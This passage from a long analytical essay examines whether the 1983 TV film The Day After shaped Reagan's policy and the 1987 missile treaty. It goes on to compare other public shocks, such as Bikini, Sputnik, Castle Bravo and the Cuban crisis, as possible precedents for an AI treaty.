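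Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found occurred among people who had missed the film as well as those who had seen it, which is the most intriguing result for the theory of common knowledge. Owning a television in November 1983, or having colleagues who did, seems to have been enough to produce these changes.

Common knowledge may have played a role here. A woman who spent that Sunday evening ironing instead of watching the film still knew that half her office had seen it show people burning to death in Kansas, and her colleagues knew that she knew. She could bring up nuclear war on Monday without seeming strange. On this account, the film affected her because she knew so many others had watched it, even though she hadn't.

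Schofield and Pavelchak's simpler explanation is that the controversy contributed to the film's impact. For weeks, people had read in newspapers and on magazine covers, and heard from teachers, how disturbing it would be. Someone can be alarmed by an article without thinking about who else is reading it. Other news was alarming too. On 30 October Sagan had described "nuclear winter", a global freeze after a nuclear war, in a magazine with 80 million readers, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in West Germany. The survey itself may have had an effect, since people are likely to think more about nuclear war just after a stranger has questioned them about it. These influences are impossible to separate without a comparison group that missed both the film and the controversy.

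The fading is evidence that people thought about nuclear war because of the publicity, rather than because they knew the whole country had watched. Anyone who knew that in November would still have known it in January. If that knowledge had been the cause, they had no obvious reason to stop after a few weeks, whereas people do stop thinking about a subject when the newspapers drop it. This evidence isn't decisive, because a fact can remain common knowledge after people lose interest in it.

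A direct test would measure second-order beliefs. Researchers could have asked people in early November, and again in December, what share of Americans they thought would support a freeze, or would join a group if others did. Fiske's review covers the film's effects on people's thoughts, images, feelings, policy preferences and intentions, but describes no such question about other viewers. The closest evidence it reports is an experiment suggesting that the film upset people more because everyone expected it to be upsetting. That experiment doesn't address whether viewers thought others would act.

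Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't help much either, because people chose whether to watch. Fiske mentions a study suggesting that those who tuned in may have been particularly likely to expect a powerful experience, and so to have one. The before-and-after surveys partly avoid this problem for the sample as a whole, but not for the finding that viewers' intentions rose more than other people's, since those who watched may already have been closer to joining something.

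There is another reason to doubt that a new awareness of other people's views had much effect in 1983. Pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately agree but think they are alone, can hardly have been the obstacle, because people who disliked the arms race already knew that many others did too. Newspapers had been reporting polls in favour of a freeze for over a year, and in June 1982 at least half a million people had marched through New York against nuclear weapons. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan remarked that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know". If most people already knew that everyone dreaded nuclear war, the film could have added little common knowledge, at least within the United States.

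Fiske warned her audience of doctors and scientists about the reverse mistake. Because they thought about nuclear war constantly, they were liable to assume that everyone shared their urgency, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. She also cited a survey in which college students' views on nuclear war resembled what they thought their parents believed, not what their parents actually believed. People who worry about AI could make the same mistake if they mostly talk to each other.

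### Audiences in other countries

Two British films that mix documentary and drama reached their audiences in different ways. The BBC made Peter Watkins's *The War Game* in 1965 but judged it too disturbing to broadcast and kept it off television until 1985, though people could see it in cinemas and at meetings. In 1984 the BBC broadcast *Threads*, about the destruction of Sheffield, to the whole country at once.

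Comparing *The War Game* with *Threads* is roughly like comparing the CD with the loudspeaker in Oaxaca. Someone who saw *The War Game* at a meeting in 1970 learned much the same about nuclear war as someone who watched *Threads* at home, and could see the other people in the hall, but had no reason to think that the rest of Britain had seen it too. The comparison would make a poor experiment because the audiences watched up to nineteen years apart, those at the meetings had chosen to come, and the BBC's ban was well known, so even people who had never seen *The War Game* could infer that it contained something alarming.

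The timing also weakens the case for crediting *Threads* with public opposition to nuclear weapons. The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* notes that massive antinuclear demonstrations took place in Britain and elsewhere in Europe in the autumn of 1983, almost a year before the BBC showed *Threads*. As in America, the public was already arguing about nuclear weapons when the film aired.

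*The Apocalypse Will Be Televised*, a thesis on the nuclear dramas that Americans saw in the 1980s, including *Threads*, argues that television probably confused people by showing them fact and fiction without distinguishing the two. The claim is based on interpreting the programmes rather than surveying viewers, and people who had watched *The Day After* gave fairly coherent answers about food and medical care. Still, a government that wanted to dismiss such a film could use any confusion to do so.

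For coordination between rivals, the audience in the rival country matters most. Euronews' *The nuclear war film that changed Reagan's mind* (2023) reports that the film was shown in the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Cuba after the American broadcast. Because those showings came later, only the American audience shared the viewing on 20 November 1983. The list of countries also doesn't show how many people there watched the film or what they thought of it.

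Soviet officials could have read the American polls, which showed a frightened public that still wanted a mutual freeze, doubted that Moscow would keep to one, and had moved slightly towards its president. Those results would have given them little reason to expect American restraint. But the polls couldn't show how the film had affected Reagan, because a random sample of the public doesn't measure the reactions of the few people who can sign a treaty.

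## Diplomatic records from The Day After to the 1987 missile treaty

Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* on tape at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on the morning of 10 October 1983. ABC broadcast it almost six weeks later, in November, so its effect on him that morning did not depend on the huge audience that later watched it together.

The sequence of events from that viewing to the treaty was much longer than popular accounts suggest. In *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*, Meyer recalls reporters telling him that his film had changed nobody's mind about winning a nuclear war. He replies that it changed the president's. He says Reagan had thought such a war winnable, was shocked by the film, and ended up flying to Iceland to meet the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and sign the missile treaty. The two leaders did meet in Iceland, but they signed nothing there.

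| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 1983 | Reagan watches the film |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO holds the nuclear exercise Able Archer 83 |
| 18 November 1983 | Military chiefs brief Reagan on the American nuclear war plan |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
| 23 November 1983 | The Soviet Union walks out of talks on medium-range missiles |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech on relations with Moscow |
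| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev first meet, in Geneva |
| October 1986 | They meet in Reykjavik and fail to agree |
| January 1987 | Soviet television buys the rights to the film |
| 8 December 1987 | They sign the missile treaty in Washington |

### What Reagan wrote at the time

People who credit the film usually quote only part of what Reagan wrote about it. Reagan's *Diary Entry* for 10 October calls the film "very effective" and says it left him "greatly depressed". His own reaction was that the United States had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and see that there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy. He couldn't say whether the film would help the "anti nukes", and he didn't mention talking to the Soviets.

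Reagan's next diary comment on the film, on 18 November, two days before the broadcast, is less friendly. He calls it "anti-nuke" propaganda and says that the administration is going to "take it over". He expected George Shultz to appear on ABC after the film and argue that America must carry on as it was. *A chance for a propaganda coup?* (Hänni, 2016), a study of how the White House handled the film, also describes the administration as seeing a chance to promote its own nuclear policies. Reagan's entry for 20 November, the night of the broadcast, mentions an Israeli air raid, the Errol Flynn film *Robin Hood* and missing his wife, but not *The Day After*. He had already seen *The Day After*, so its absence from the entry means little.

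The entry for 18 November also contains the best evidence that Reagan's thinking was changing. He wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should, without going soft on them, tell them nobody intended to attack them. He and Shultz had just discussed setting up a small group of Soviet experts to help open channels to Moscow. This second-order belief about Soviet fears matters because a country that expects an attack won't lower its guard. But Reagan doesn't say what gave him the idea. He is unlikely to have got it from The Day After, which is set in Kansas and shows almost nothing of what Soviet leaders think.

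Later that day, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Reagan on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience". The chiefs had worked on the plan for two years after he requested it in October 1981, so the briefing would have happened without the film.

In his memoir, *An American Life* (1990), Reagan reproduces his diary entry on the film, then describes the briefing and says that the events in it resembled those in the ABC movie in several ways. He says that some people at the Pentagon still thought a nuclear war was winnable, and that he thought they were crazy. He doesn't mention the treaty in this passage, although some writers rely on it to say that the memoir directly links the film to the treaty. The passage does suggest that the film played a smaller role by giving him images to go with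 the generals' charts five weeks later. That is plausible, though he was writing seven years afterwards.

Few people in the White House seem to have known that Reagan had watched *The Day After*. In a memo dated 3 November, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, the head of the White House Office of Policy Information, Kevin Hopkins, urged the president's counsellor Edwin Meese to see the film with Reagan "if you have not already done so". The screening had taken place more than three weeks earlier, and Hopkins apparently didn't know about it. If Reagan's own staff didn't know he had seen the film, the Soviet leadership could hardly have drawn any conclusions from his having seen it.

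### Whether he had a mind to change

In StarTalk's 2023 podcast episode *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War*, Meyer again said that Reagan took office believing that a nuclear war could be won. Some of Reagan's appointees talked as if they believed something similar. Overpeck quotes Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official who thought Americans could survive in ditches covered with doors and dirt if there were "enough shovels to go around".

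Reagan himself was speaking against nuclear war before he saw *The Day After*. In a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before he saw the film, he declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) points out that his best-known attack on the Soviet Union, the "evil empire" speech of March 1983, also called for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals and one day eliminating them. Later that month he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a missile shield, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

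David Craig also credits the film, but more cautiously than Meyer does. In *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, a 2023 CNN article, Lowry quotes him as saying that the film gave Reagan "the license to come out as a nuclear abolitionist". On this view, Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons all along, and the film made it easier for him to say so. But he had already said so to an audience of evangelical Christians in March. Hoffman (2026), in *The Brink of War*, a review of a new film about the Reykjavik summit, writes that Reagan's abolitionism stayed largely hidden from the public until 1986. Both can be true, because he expressed the hope in the middle of an anti-communist speech, where it was easy to ignore.

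The terms of the treaty also predate the film. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. In 1983 Hopkins drafted a television address for him that mentioned this offer and criticized Moscow for refusing it. In 1987 Moscow accepted something close to the offer, extended to the whole world. Many people suspected in 1981 that some American officials liked the offer because they expected a refusal, so it mattered that Reagan still meant it when the Soviets agreed. But by 1987 the Soviets had changed their position on these missiles more than the Americans had.

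Another film probably did affect policy through Reagan alone. In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Its co-writer Lawrence Lasker, whose parents were friends of the Reagans, told StarTalk that he sent the film to Camp David for its opening weekend. The president then asked his generals whether such a thing could happen, and they investigated and reported that it could. The other writer, Walter Parkes, traces some of today's computer security rules to that screening. Both men had just received an award for the film's influence, so they weren't neutral witnesses. Still, their claim is easier to believe than Meyer's, because a president can order his own government to secure its computers without Soviet agreement.

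### The message to the director

The historian Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, notes that many famous Cold War anecdotes are false. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, probably never banged his shoe on a table at the United Nations. The most quoted evidence for the influence of *The Day After* is also a false anecdote. In it, Reagan sent Meyer a telegram after his summit with Gorbachev, telling him not to think his movie had no part in it, "because it did".

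Meyer reportedly told the film magazine *Empire* in 2010 that the telegram was a myth and that the sentiment came from a friend's letter to him. He guessed that the story had started with editing notes the White House sent during production. The ABC executive Brandon Stoddard also said the administration had asked for edits, according to a CNN report carried by KION, a Californian television station. The White House may well have complained about the film before it aired, but there is no good evidence that it thanked the film-makers afterwards.

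Meyer also told StarTalk that Edmund Morris, Reagan's official biographer, had told him that the only time he saw the president "lose it" was after Reagan watched the film. Morris didn't become the official biographer until 1985, so he is unlikely to have been there. He may have been describing what he found in Reagan's papers, in which case the story repeats the diary entry at third hand.

### The case for a reversal

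In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer made the film part of a more serious argument, that American policy towards the Soviet Union changed abruptly with Reagan's speech of 16 January 1984. Until then, Reagan had mostly spoken about Soviet aggression and the need to rearm. In that speech, he spoke about dangerous misunderstandings and common interests, and imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and discovering how much they had in common.

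Gorbachev can't have caused the change, because he took power fourteen months later. Fischer attributed it to a series of events in the autumn of 1983 that made Reagan fear an accidental nuclear war: the destruction of the Korean airliner, the film, the war-plan briefing and Able Archer. Reagan's diary supports her to some extent. In his entry for 18 November, eight weeks before the speech, he worried about Soviet fears and looked for a way to calm them.

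Other historians think Reagan had always intended to negotiate once he had rearmed. A secret directive he signed in January 1983 listed negotiation as one of three aims of his Soviet policy, and the next month he invited the Soviet ambassador to the White House for a long private talk. The first new missiles reached Europe in November 1983, which could explain why he sounded friendlier in January 1984. He was also about to run for re-election. His tone did not change completely, however. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) opens with the joke Reagan made into a microphone in August 1984, that he had outlawed Russia forever and "we begin bombing in five minutes".

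Contrary to the popular story, the negotiations at first moved away from a treaty. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union pulled out of the Geneva talks on medium-range missiles in protest at the new American deployments, according to the page for Reagan's diary entry of 23 November. The two sides didn't resume talks on these missiles, which the treaty eventually banned, until March 1985, well over a year later.

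Luc-André Brunet, a historian interviewed by The Open University, thinks Reagan did become more conciliatory from the autumn of 1983, especially after Gorbachev came to power, but he sees the film more as a reflection of the mood than as a cause of it. Fischer's evidence fits that view nearly as well as it fits her own, because four alarming events happened within three months and the record doesn't separate their effects.

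### How dangerous Able Archer was

In Able Archer 83, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the exercise's fictional scenario, the Soviet army crosses into West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO responds first with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities. Many historians believe Soviet leaders wrongly thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

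The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, which draws on a book by Nate Jones, describes an American general, Leonard Perroots, who saw signs that Soviet forces had gone on high alert during the Able Archer 83 exercise. He chose not to respond in kind, which may have prevented a war. The exercise ran for five days, although The Conversation has the scare lasting ten. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) cites an air force report written at the time to correct an account that had the exercise starting on 2 November.

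Miles concluded from archives in the former Soviet bloc that the scare never happened. The main evidence for it had been Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence programme meant to detect preparations for a surprise attack. Miles found that in November 1983 the programme was little more than a research project, and that Warsaw Pact officials watched the exercise calmly. He also quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and soon to be Soviet leader, telling the East German spy chief in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". Miles lists more than a dozen works that take the opposite view and a smaller number of historians who share his doubts.

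Fischer's argument depends on what Reagan believed, because a president could be frightened into diplomacy by a danger that didn't exist. Miles accepts that some people in the West may sincerely have come to think Able Archer almost led to war, but says they were wrong. The timing is a problem for Fischer's argument, since it's unclear how much Reagan had heard about a Soviet reaction by mid-January. The first major American intelligence assessment of the matter dates from May 1984 and concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war. A 1990 review for the president's intelligence advisers criticised that conclusion as too relaxed.

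Miles's documents also suggest that the two governments did not need a film to learn that they shared a fear. At Leonid Brezhnev's funeral in November 1982, Andropov told Vice President George Bush and Shultz that unless both capitals behaved soberly the result "could only be catastrophe". In June 1983 he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that war might start through miscalculation, and called this the two countries' "common foe". A record of that conversation is in Reagan's presidential library. Like the American public, both governments already dreaded a nuclear war, and they had told each other so, but they still doubted each other's intentions.

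### What Gorbachev changed

Gorbachev inherited a weak economy and an enormous military budget, and he needed a calmer world to reform at home. Carnegie Council's *Ethics on Film* (2026), a discussion of the film Hoffman reviewed, finds his motives for negotiating much clearer than Reagan's. The economy can't be the whole explanation, since earlier Soviet leaders had faced much the same problems and kept building weapons. It also doesn't explain why the first big agreement covered medium-range missiles, which were a small part of either side's arsenal.

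The missiles help explain that, because the new American Pershing II could reach targets deep in the western Soviet Union within minutes. Miles quotes the commander of Soviet missile defences, who called the new weapons a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". Moscow had promised its allies that it would stop the deployment and had failed. Trading its own missiles for the removal of the Pershings was a better deal for Moscow in 1987 than in 1981, when the Pershings were only planned. This supports Reagan's defenders, who say that rearming produced the treaty. It also helps explain why the Soviets initially left the talks over his decision to deploy.

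At Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev issued a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used this line in 1982, and both leaders had now endorsed it in front of the world's press. Perhaps more than any other event in these years, the statement made their shared view of nuclear war common knowledge, or close to it, though it didn't require either side to give up any weapons.

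They met again at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Hoffman, who covered the summit for *The Washington Post*, says Gorbachev was the first to propose radical cuts. Reagan was enthusiastic, and they came very close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan wouldn't accept. Reagan offered to share the technology. In the new film, Gorbachev retorts that the Americans won't even share dairy equipment. The summit ended without an agreement, and one American negotiator was close to tears.

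Gorbachev made the treaty possible four months later, when he dropped his demand that a deal on medium-range missiles depend on one about missile defence. That December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of these missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

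The treaty let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases, watch missiles being destroyed, and stay outside a missile factory for years. Reagan and Gorbachev still wanted to count each other's missiles, even though they had publicly agreed about the horror of nuclear war and had talked for many hours with only their interpreters present.

### What Soviet audiences saw

Some members of Congress recognized that the film needed a Soviet audience as well as an American one. Three days before the broadcast, Representative Elliott Levitas and 91 co-sponsors introduced a resolution calling for efforts to have the film shown to the Soviet public, but nothing came of it for three years.

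The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets License ABC Film About Nuclear Horror* (January 1987) reports that Soviet state television had just bought the rights to the film. The Soviets had opened negotiations about five weeks earlier, roughly two months after the Reykjavik summit. They agreed to translate the script accurately and add no commentary, and they could show the film at any time in the three years from 1 February. ABC was considering repeating it in America on the same day, which would have created something like the shared viewing that Harris and Raskin imagine for AI.

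Later accounts usually date the Soviet broadcast to 1987, though Harris's date of 1989 would also fall within the licence period. On either date, ordinary Soviet viewers saw the film on television only after Gorbachev had offered deep cuts at Reykjavik. Some Soviet officials could have seen it earlier, because it played in cinemas in parts of the Eastern bloc and Polish television showed it before the Soviet Union did. But neither Meyer nor Craig says that Gorbachev had seen it in their interviews about the film's influence. The purchase is better evidence that relations had already improved than that the film improved them.

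Films also went from the Soviet Union to the United States. In February 1987 the American cable channel WTBS scheduled *Letters From a Dead Man*, which is set after a nuclear war, against a heavily promoted ABC series. The Los Angeles Times article *And Turner Launches a Counterattack on WTBS* called the film about as bleak as a film can be. It also describes how NBC promoted its own comedy with a commercial in which a couple got bored with someone speaking Russian on television and changed the channel.

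Scientists did better than film-makers at reaching both countries at once. American scientists at a conference in Washington discussed nuclear winter by satellite with colleagues in Moscow on 1 November 1983, two days after Carl Sagan's magazine article on the subject appeared. Each group could see the other on a screen. Soviet scientists had run their own climate model and got a similar result. Both sides had therefore checked the finding, and each could watch the other accept it.

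This was one of several "space bridges", live television links between American and Soviet audiences. The first, in 1982, connected a rock festival in California with a studio in Moscow. Unlike a film, the links let people on each side question the other and hear the answers. The talk-show host Phil Donahue and the Soviet journalist Vladimir Pozner presented the most popular ones later in the decade, on subjects from war to sex. By Pozner's account, these drew about 180 million viewers in the Soviet Union but only 8 million in the United States, so an American president had little reason to think that his own voters had been watching.

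There is better evidence that the idea of nuclear winter reached both leaders than that *The Day After* did. Reagan brought up nuclear winter in a newspaper interview in early 1985, and Gorbachev said in 2000 that Russian and American scientists' work on it had been a great stimulus to act. But Gorbachev was speaking thirteen years after the treaty, and he may have preferred to credit science rather than a shortage of money. Fear of nuclear winter also doesn't explain the treaty well, because the treaty removed only about one in twenty of the world's warheads and left more than enough to cause the winter the scientists had described.

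### One leader, a public mood, or neither

The film might have led to the treaty by two routes, and there is more evidence for the private one, its effect on Reagan himself. Reagan said that the film depressed him, and he remembered it when he wrote about the war-plan briefing. It may have made him quicker to worry about an accidental war and a little keener to talk. But he already hated nuclear weapons, and the lesson he wrote down the day he watched it was to keep a strong deterrent. The briefing had been in preparation for two years, and the American offer on medium-range missiles was also two years old. Both would still have happened if ABC had shelved the film.

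The public route is weaker, since surveys found hardly any change in what Americans wanted their government to do. Most of the public pressure on Reagan came earlier, from the freeze movement and the huge protests in Western Europe. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, six months before the broadcast. Craig's idea of a "license" requires the film to have persuaded Reagan that voters would now accept abolition, but Reagan wrote in his diary two days before the broadcast that he planned to use the film to defend existing policy.

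Neither route explains why the Soviet Union accepted terms in 1987 that it had rejected in 1981. It's hard to see who other than Gorbachev would have accepted them by then. Andropov also feared an accidental war, and told American visitors so, but Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks while he was leader.

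## Historical comparison of demonstrations, accidents and treaties

One film and one treaty, four years apart, can't show how often public shocks lead to agreements. People who want an AI treaty also tend to look for models among agreements that governments made. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites scholars who draw on the 1987 missile treaty, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and advises on their safety. These are sensible sources of treaty language, but judging whether a frightening event will produce a treaty also requires studying frightening events that didn't lead to one.

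| Event | Who saw it | What governments agreed | Delay | What was ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini atomic tests, July 1946 | Officials from 11 foreign countries and over 100 journalists | Nothing | – | A UN commission and an American plan |
| Castle Bravo fallout, March 1954 | Islanders and fishermen, then newspaper readers worldwide | A ban on nuclear tests, except underground | 9 years | Very little in 1954 |
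| Sputnik, October 1957 | Anyone with a suitable radio | Nothing at the time | – | Very little |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Both leaders and a worldwide public | A hotline | 8 months | The idea and the equipment |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Americans and foreign regulators | No treaty | – | The IAEA and voluntary standards |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Scientists, then the public | Cuts in the chemicals responsible | 28 months | A framework treaty and likely substitutes |
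| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Most of Europe | Two conventions on nuclear accidents | 5 months | The IAEA and its written guidelines |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Television viewers worldwide | A non-binding plan | 6 months | The IAEA and the existing conventions |

### A demonstration that never happened

The idea of staging a demonstration to make a treaty possible predates the first nuclear explosion. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by seven scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, urged the US government to reveal the weapon "before the eyes of representatives of all United Nations", in a desert or on a barren island. "United Nations" then mainly meant the wartime alliance, which included the Soviet Union.

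The Franck Report argued that every great power would dread nuclear war, so "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a deal. This is in effect a stag hunt. The report warned that if the bomb first appeared without warning over a Japanese city, other countries would find it hard to believe that America wanted to abolish it. But by demonstrating the bomb on an empty island, America could show how terrible the weapon was and that it had chosen not to use it. In terms of the earlier models, this would have raised q as well as D, whereas most warnings about AI show only the danger.

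The Franck Report also warned that if no agreement followed at once, the demonstration would mean "a flying start of an unlimited armaments race". It argued that anyone who thought a race inevitable should therefore want to keep the bomb hidden for as long as possible, so that rivals would have to guess whether it worked. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

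The government rejected a demonstration of the bomb, mostly for reasons to do with Japan. At a lunch described in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested a demonstration. Others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might move American prisoners to the site or shoot down the plane, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. On 16 June the Scientific Panel (1945), whose four members included Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The panel may well have been right, but Franck's group mainly wanted to influence what happened after the war.

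Arthur Compton, another member of the panel, did address the longer term. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he objected that unless America used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. Compton and Franck both wanted to warn the world but disagreed about whether that required destroying a city, and there is no way to test who was right.

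### Bikini and the Baruch Plan

A year later the United States did explode atomic bombs in front of foreign observers. In July 1946 it set off two among more than ninety old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified documents, the US Navy wanted to know whether ships could survive an atomic bomb, and worried about its own future if they couldn't.

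The tests took place during the first serious negotiations on international control of nuclear weapons. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international agency to control dangerous atomic work everywhere, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. America would give up its bombs once the system was running. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first. President Truman had postponed the first test from May because it clashed with the UN discussions, but it still took place only seventeen days after Baruch's speech.

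Each country on the commission could send two officials and a journalist. The State Department's *Circular telegram* (1946) told them that this was an American undertaking and "not a combined or international operation", and the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* calls the foreign officials "somewhat of an afterthought". Still, both Soviet observers, Dmitry Skobeltsyn and Semyon Alexandrov, were experts already attached to the commission. Advisers to both sides of the negotiation therefore watched the same explosions from the same waters, and each knew the other was there. Diplomacy rarely gets closer to gathering everyone in a single room, which game theorists recommend for creating common knowledge.

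Alexandrov told an American scientist that the purpose was "to frighten the Soviets" and that they were "not afraid". Soviet newspapers suggested that the bombs had been a disappointment. When Alexandrov landed in San Francisco, Time reported, he announced that his own country was preparing a test and would very likely invite UN members to watch. (In the event the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in secret.)

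The operation also worked poorly as a demonstration. The first bomb missed its target and sank only five ships. Reporters twenty miles away, too far off to feel the shock wave, treated it as a virtual dud. The second bomb, exploded underwater, drenched the fleet in radioactive water. A board reporting to the American military chiefs described the contaminated ships as "radioactive stoves" that would have killed everyone aboard. The contamination was the operation's most frightening result, but distant observers couldn't see radiation, and the board's final report stayed secret until 1975.

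American Heritage's *Big Bang at Bikini* (1996) describes a strange sense of relief after the Bikini tests. The ocean hadn't caught fire, and it seemed that people could live with the bomb after all. However, Eberhart (2020), a reprint of an article from soon after the tests, reports that interviews with Americans in June and August 1946 found no change in how powerful they believed the bomb to be. About 98% of them had already heard of it, and they had presumably learned more about its power from Hiroshima than they could from the sinking of a few ships.

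The film of the second test did no better with diplomats. The State Department sent it to Moscow and to Paris, where governments were negotiating peace treaties, and about 150 people came to watch. They were minor officials and military attachés, because the senior delegates were too busy.

The New York Herald Tribune dispatch in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* records that on 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Agreement was further off than the vote suggested. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had complained about American inflexibility, and the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

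Soviet records help to explain why. By October 1946 Skobeltsyn was warning his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and Soviet diplomats added inspection to their proposals. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and may not have wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Gromyko was right, Stalin was already confident that America would keep its bombs, so he had no doubt about American intentions that a demonstration could have removed.

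Bikini wasn't a fair trial of Franck's proposal, because it came after two cities had been destroyed and while America was still making bombs. James Conant, a wartime science adviser, even argued that continued production would make the Russians more likely to agree. But Bikini does count against the simpler hope that rivals who watch a terrible weapon together will draw the same conclusion.

### Sputnik and the wrong kind of alarm

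Sputnik was a far more successful public display than Bikini. The Soviet satellite passed over most of the world in October 1957, transmitting a signal that amateurs could pick up on their own radios, so nobody had to rely on Soviet claims about the launch. Although an American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", the public was alarmed because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead.

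Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had passed a law putting large sums into science education and had created NASA. By 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was about three times its level before Sputnik. The US and Soviet governments eventually agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but it's hard to give Sputnik much credit for an agreement reached ten years later.

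AI Impacts defines a "Sputnik moment" as an event that makes people say together that they must do something, especially when a country realises that a competitor has an ability it lacks. That is close to common knowledge of a need to act, but in 1957 Americans agreed that they needed to catch up with the Soviet Union.

In a later example, India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests later that month. Americans had by then watched nuclear powers test bombs for half a century. Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* reported that a Gallup poll found little change over the previous decade in how Americans judged the atomic bomb or the chance of their country being drawn into a nuclear war.

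### Fallout, Cuba and the test ban

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini, a United States hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Radioactive ash fell on more than two hundred Marshall Islanders and on the twenty-three crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. The world learned how far the fallout had spread largely because the boat got home with its crew sick.

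Within five weeks of the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in March 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to testing. About 30 million Japanese people eventually signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Although the cause was clear and the harm had crossed borders, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union didn't sign a test ban until August 1963.

Part of the delay came from verification, because in 1954 there was no agreed way to detect violations. Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect explosions, and the three nuclear powers then stopped testing for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Underground tests were the hardest problem because they could look like earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more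 than two or three.

In August 1962 the Americans and British tried to get around this by proposing a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, but allowed them underground. The Soviet Union rejected it. Eleven months later, after the Cuban missile crisis, the three governments agreed to much the same terms in ten days of talks.

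So the crisis may have mattered more than the fallout, though the fallout had kept public attention on the subject. Each new atmospheric test added to the fallout, and researchers were finding radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. People stop discussing a film after a few weeks, but the tests kept giving them new reasons to worry.

The treaty ended most contamination of the air but did little to slow the arms race. After signing, America tested underground and carried out more nuclear tests than it had before. France and China didn't sign, and they tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

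The Cuban missile crisis was partly public and partly private. John F. Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Nikita Khrushchev's promise to remove them was broadcast on Moscow radio. Between the two broadcasts, the leaders exchanged letters about the danger of losing control, and Kennedy secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Each leader had good evidence that the other was frightened, because they had told each other so while both had a great deal to lose. A demonstration by outsiders could not easily give leaders equally good evidence of each other's fear.

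Their letters had taken hours to arrive, and the hotline, a teleprinter link agreed in June 1963, addressed that delay. Several people had suggested such a link before the crisis, including Thomas Schelling, who gave some credit to *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel about an accidental nuclear war. If he was right, fiction helped prepare officials for the idea, though they adopted it only after the crisis.

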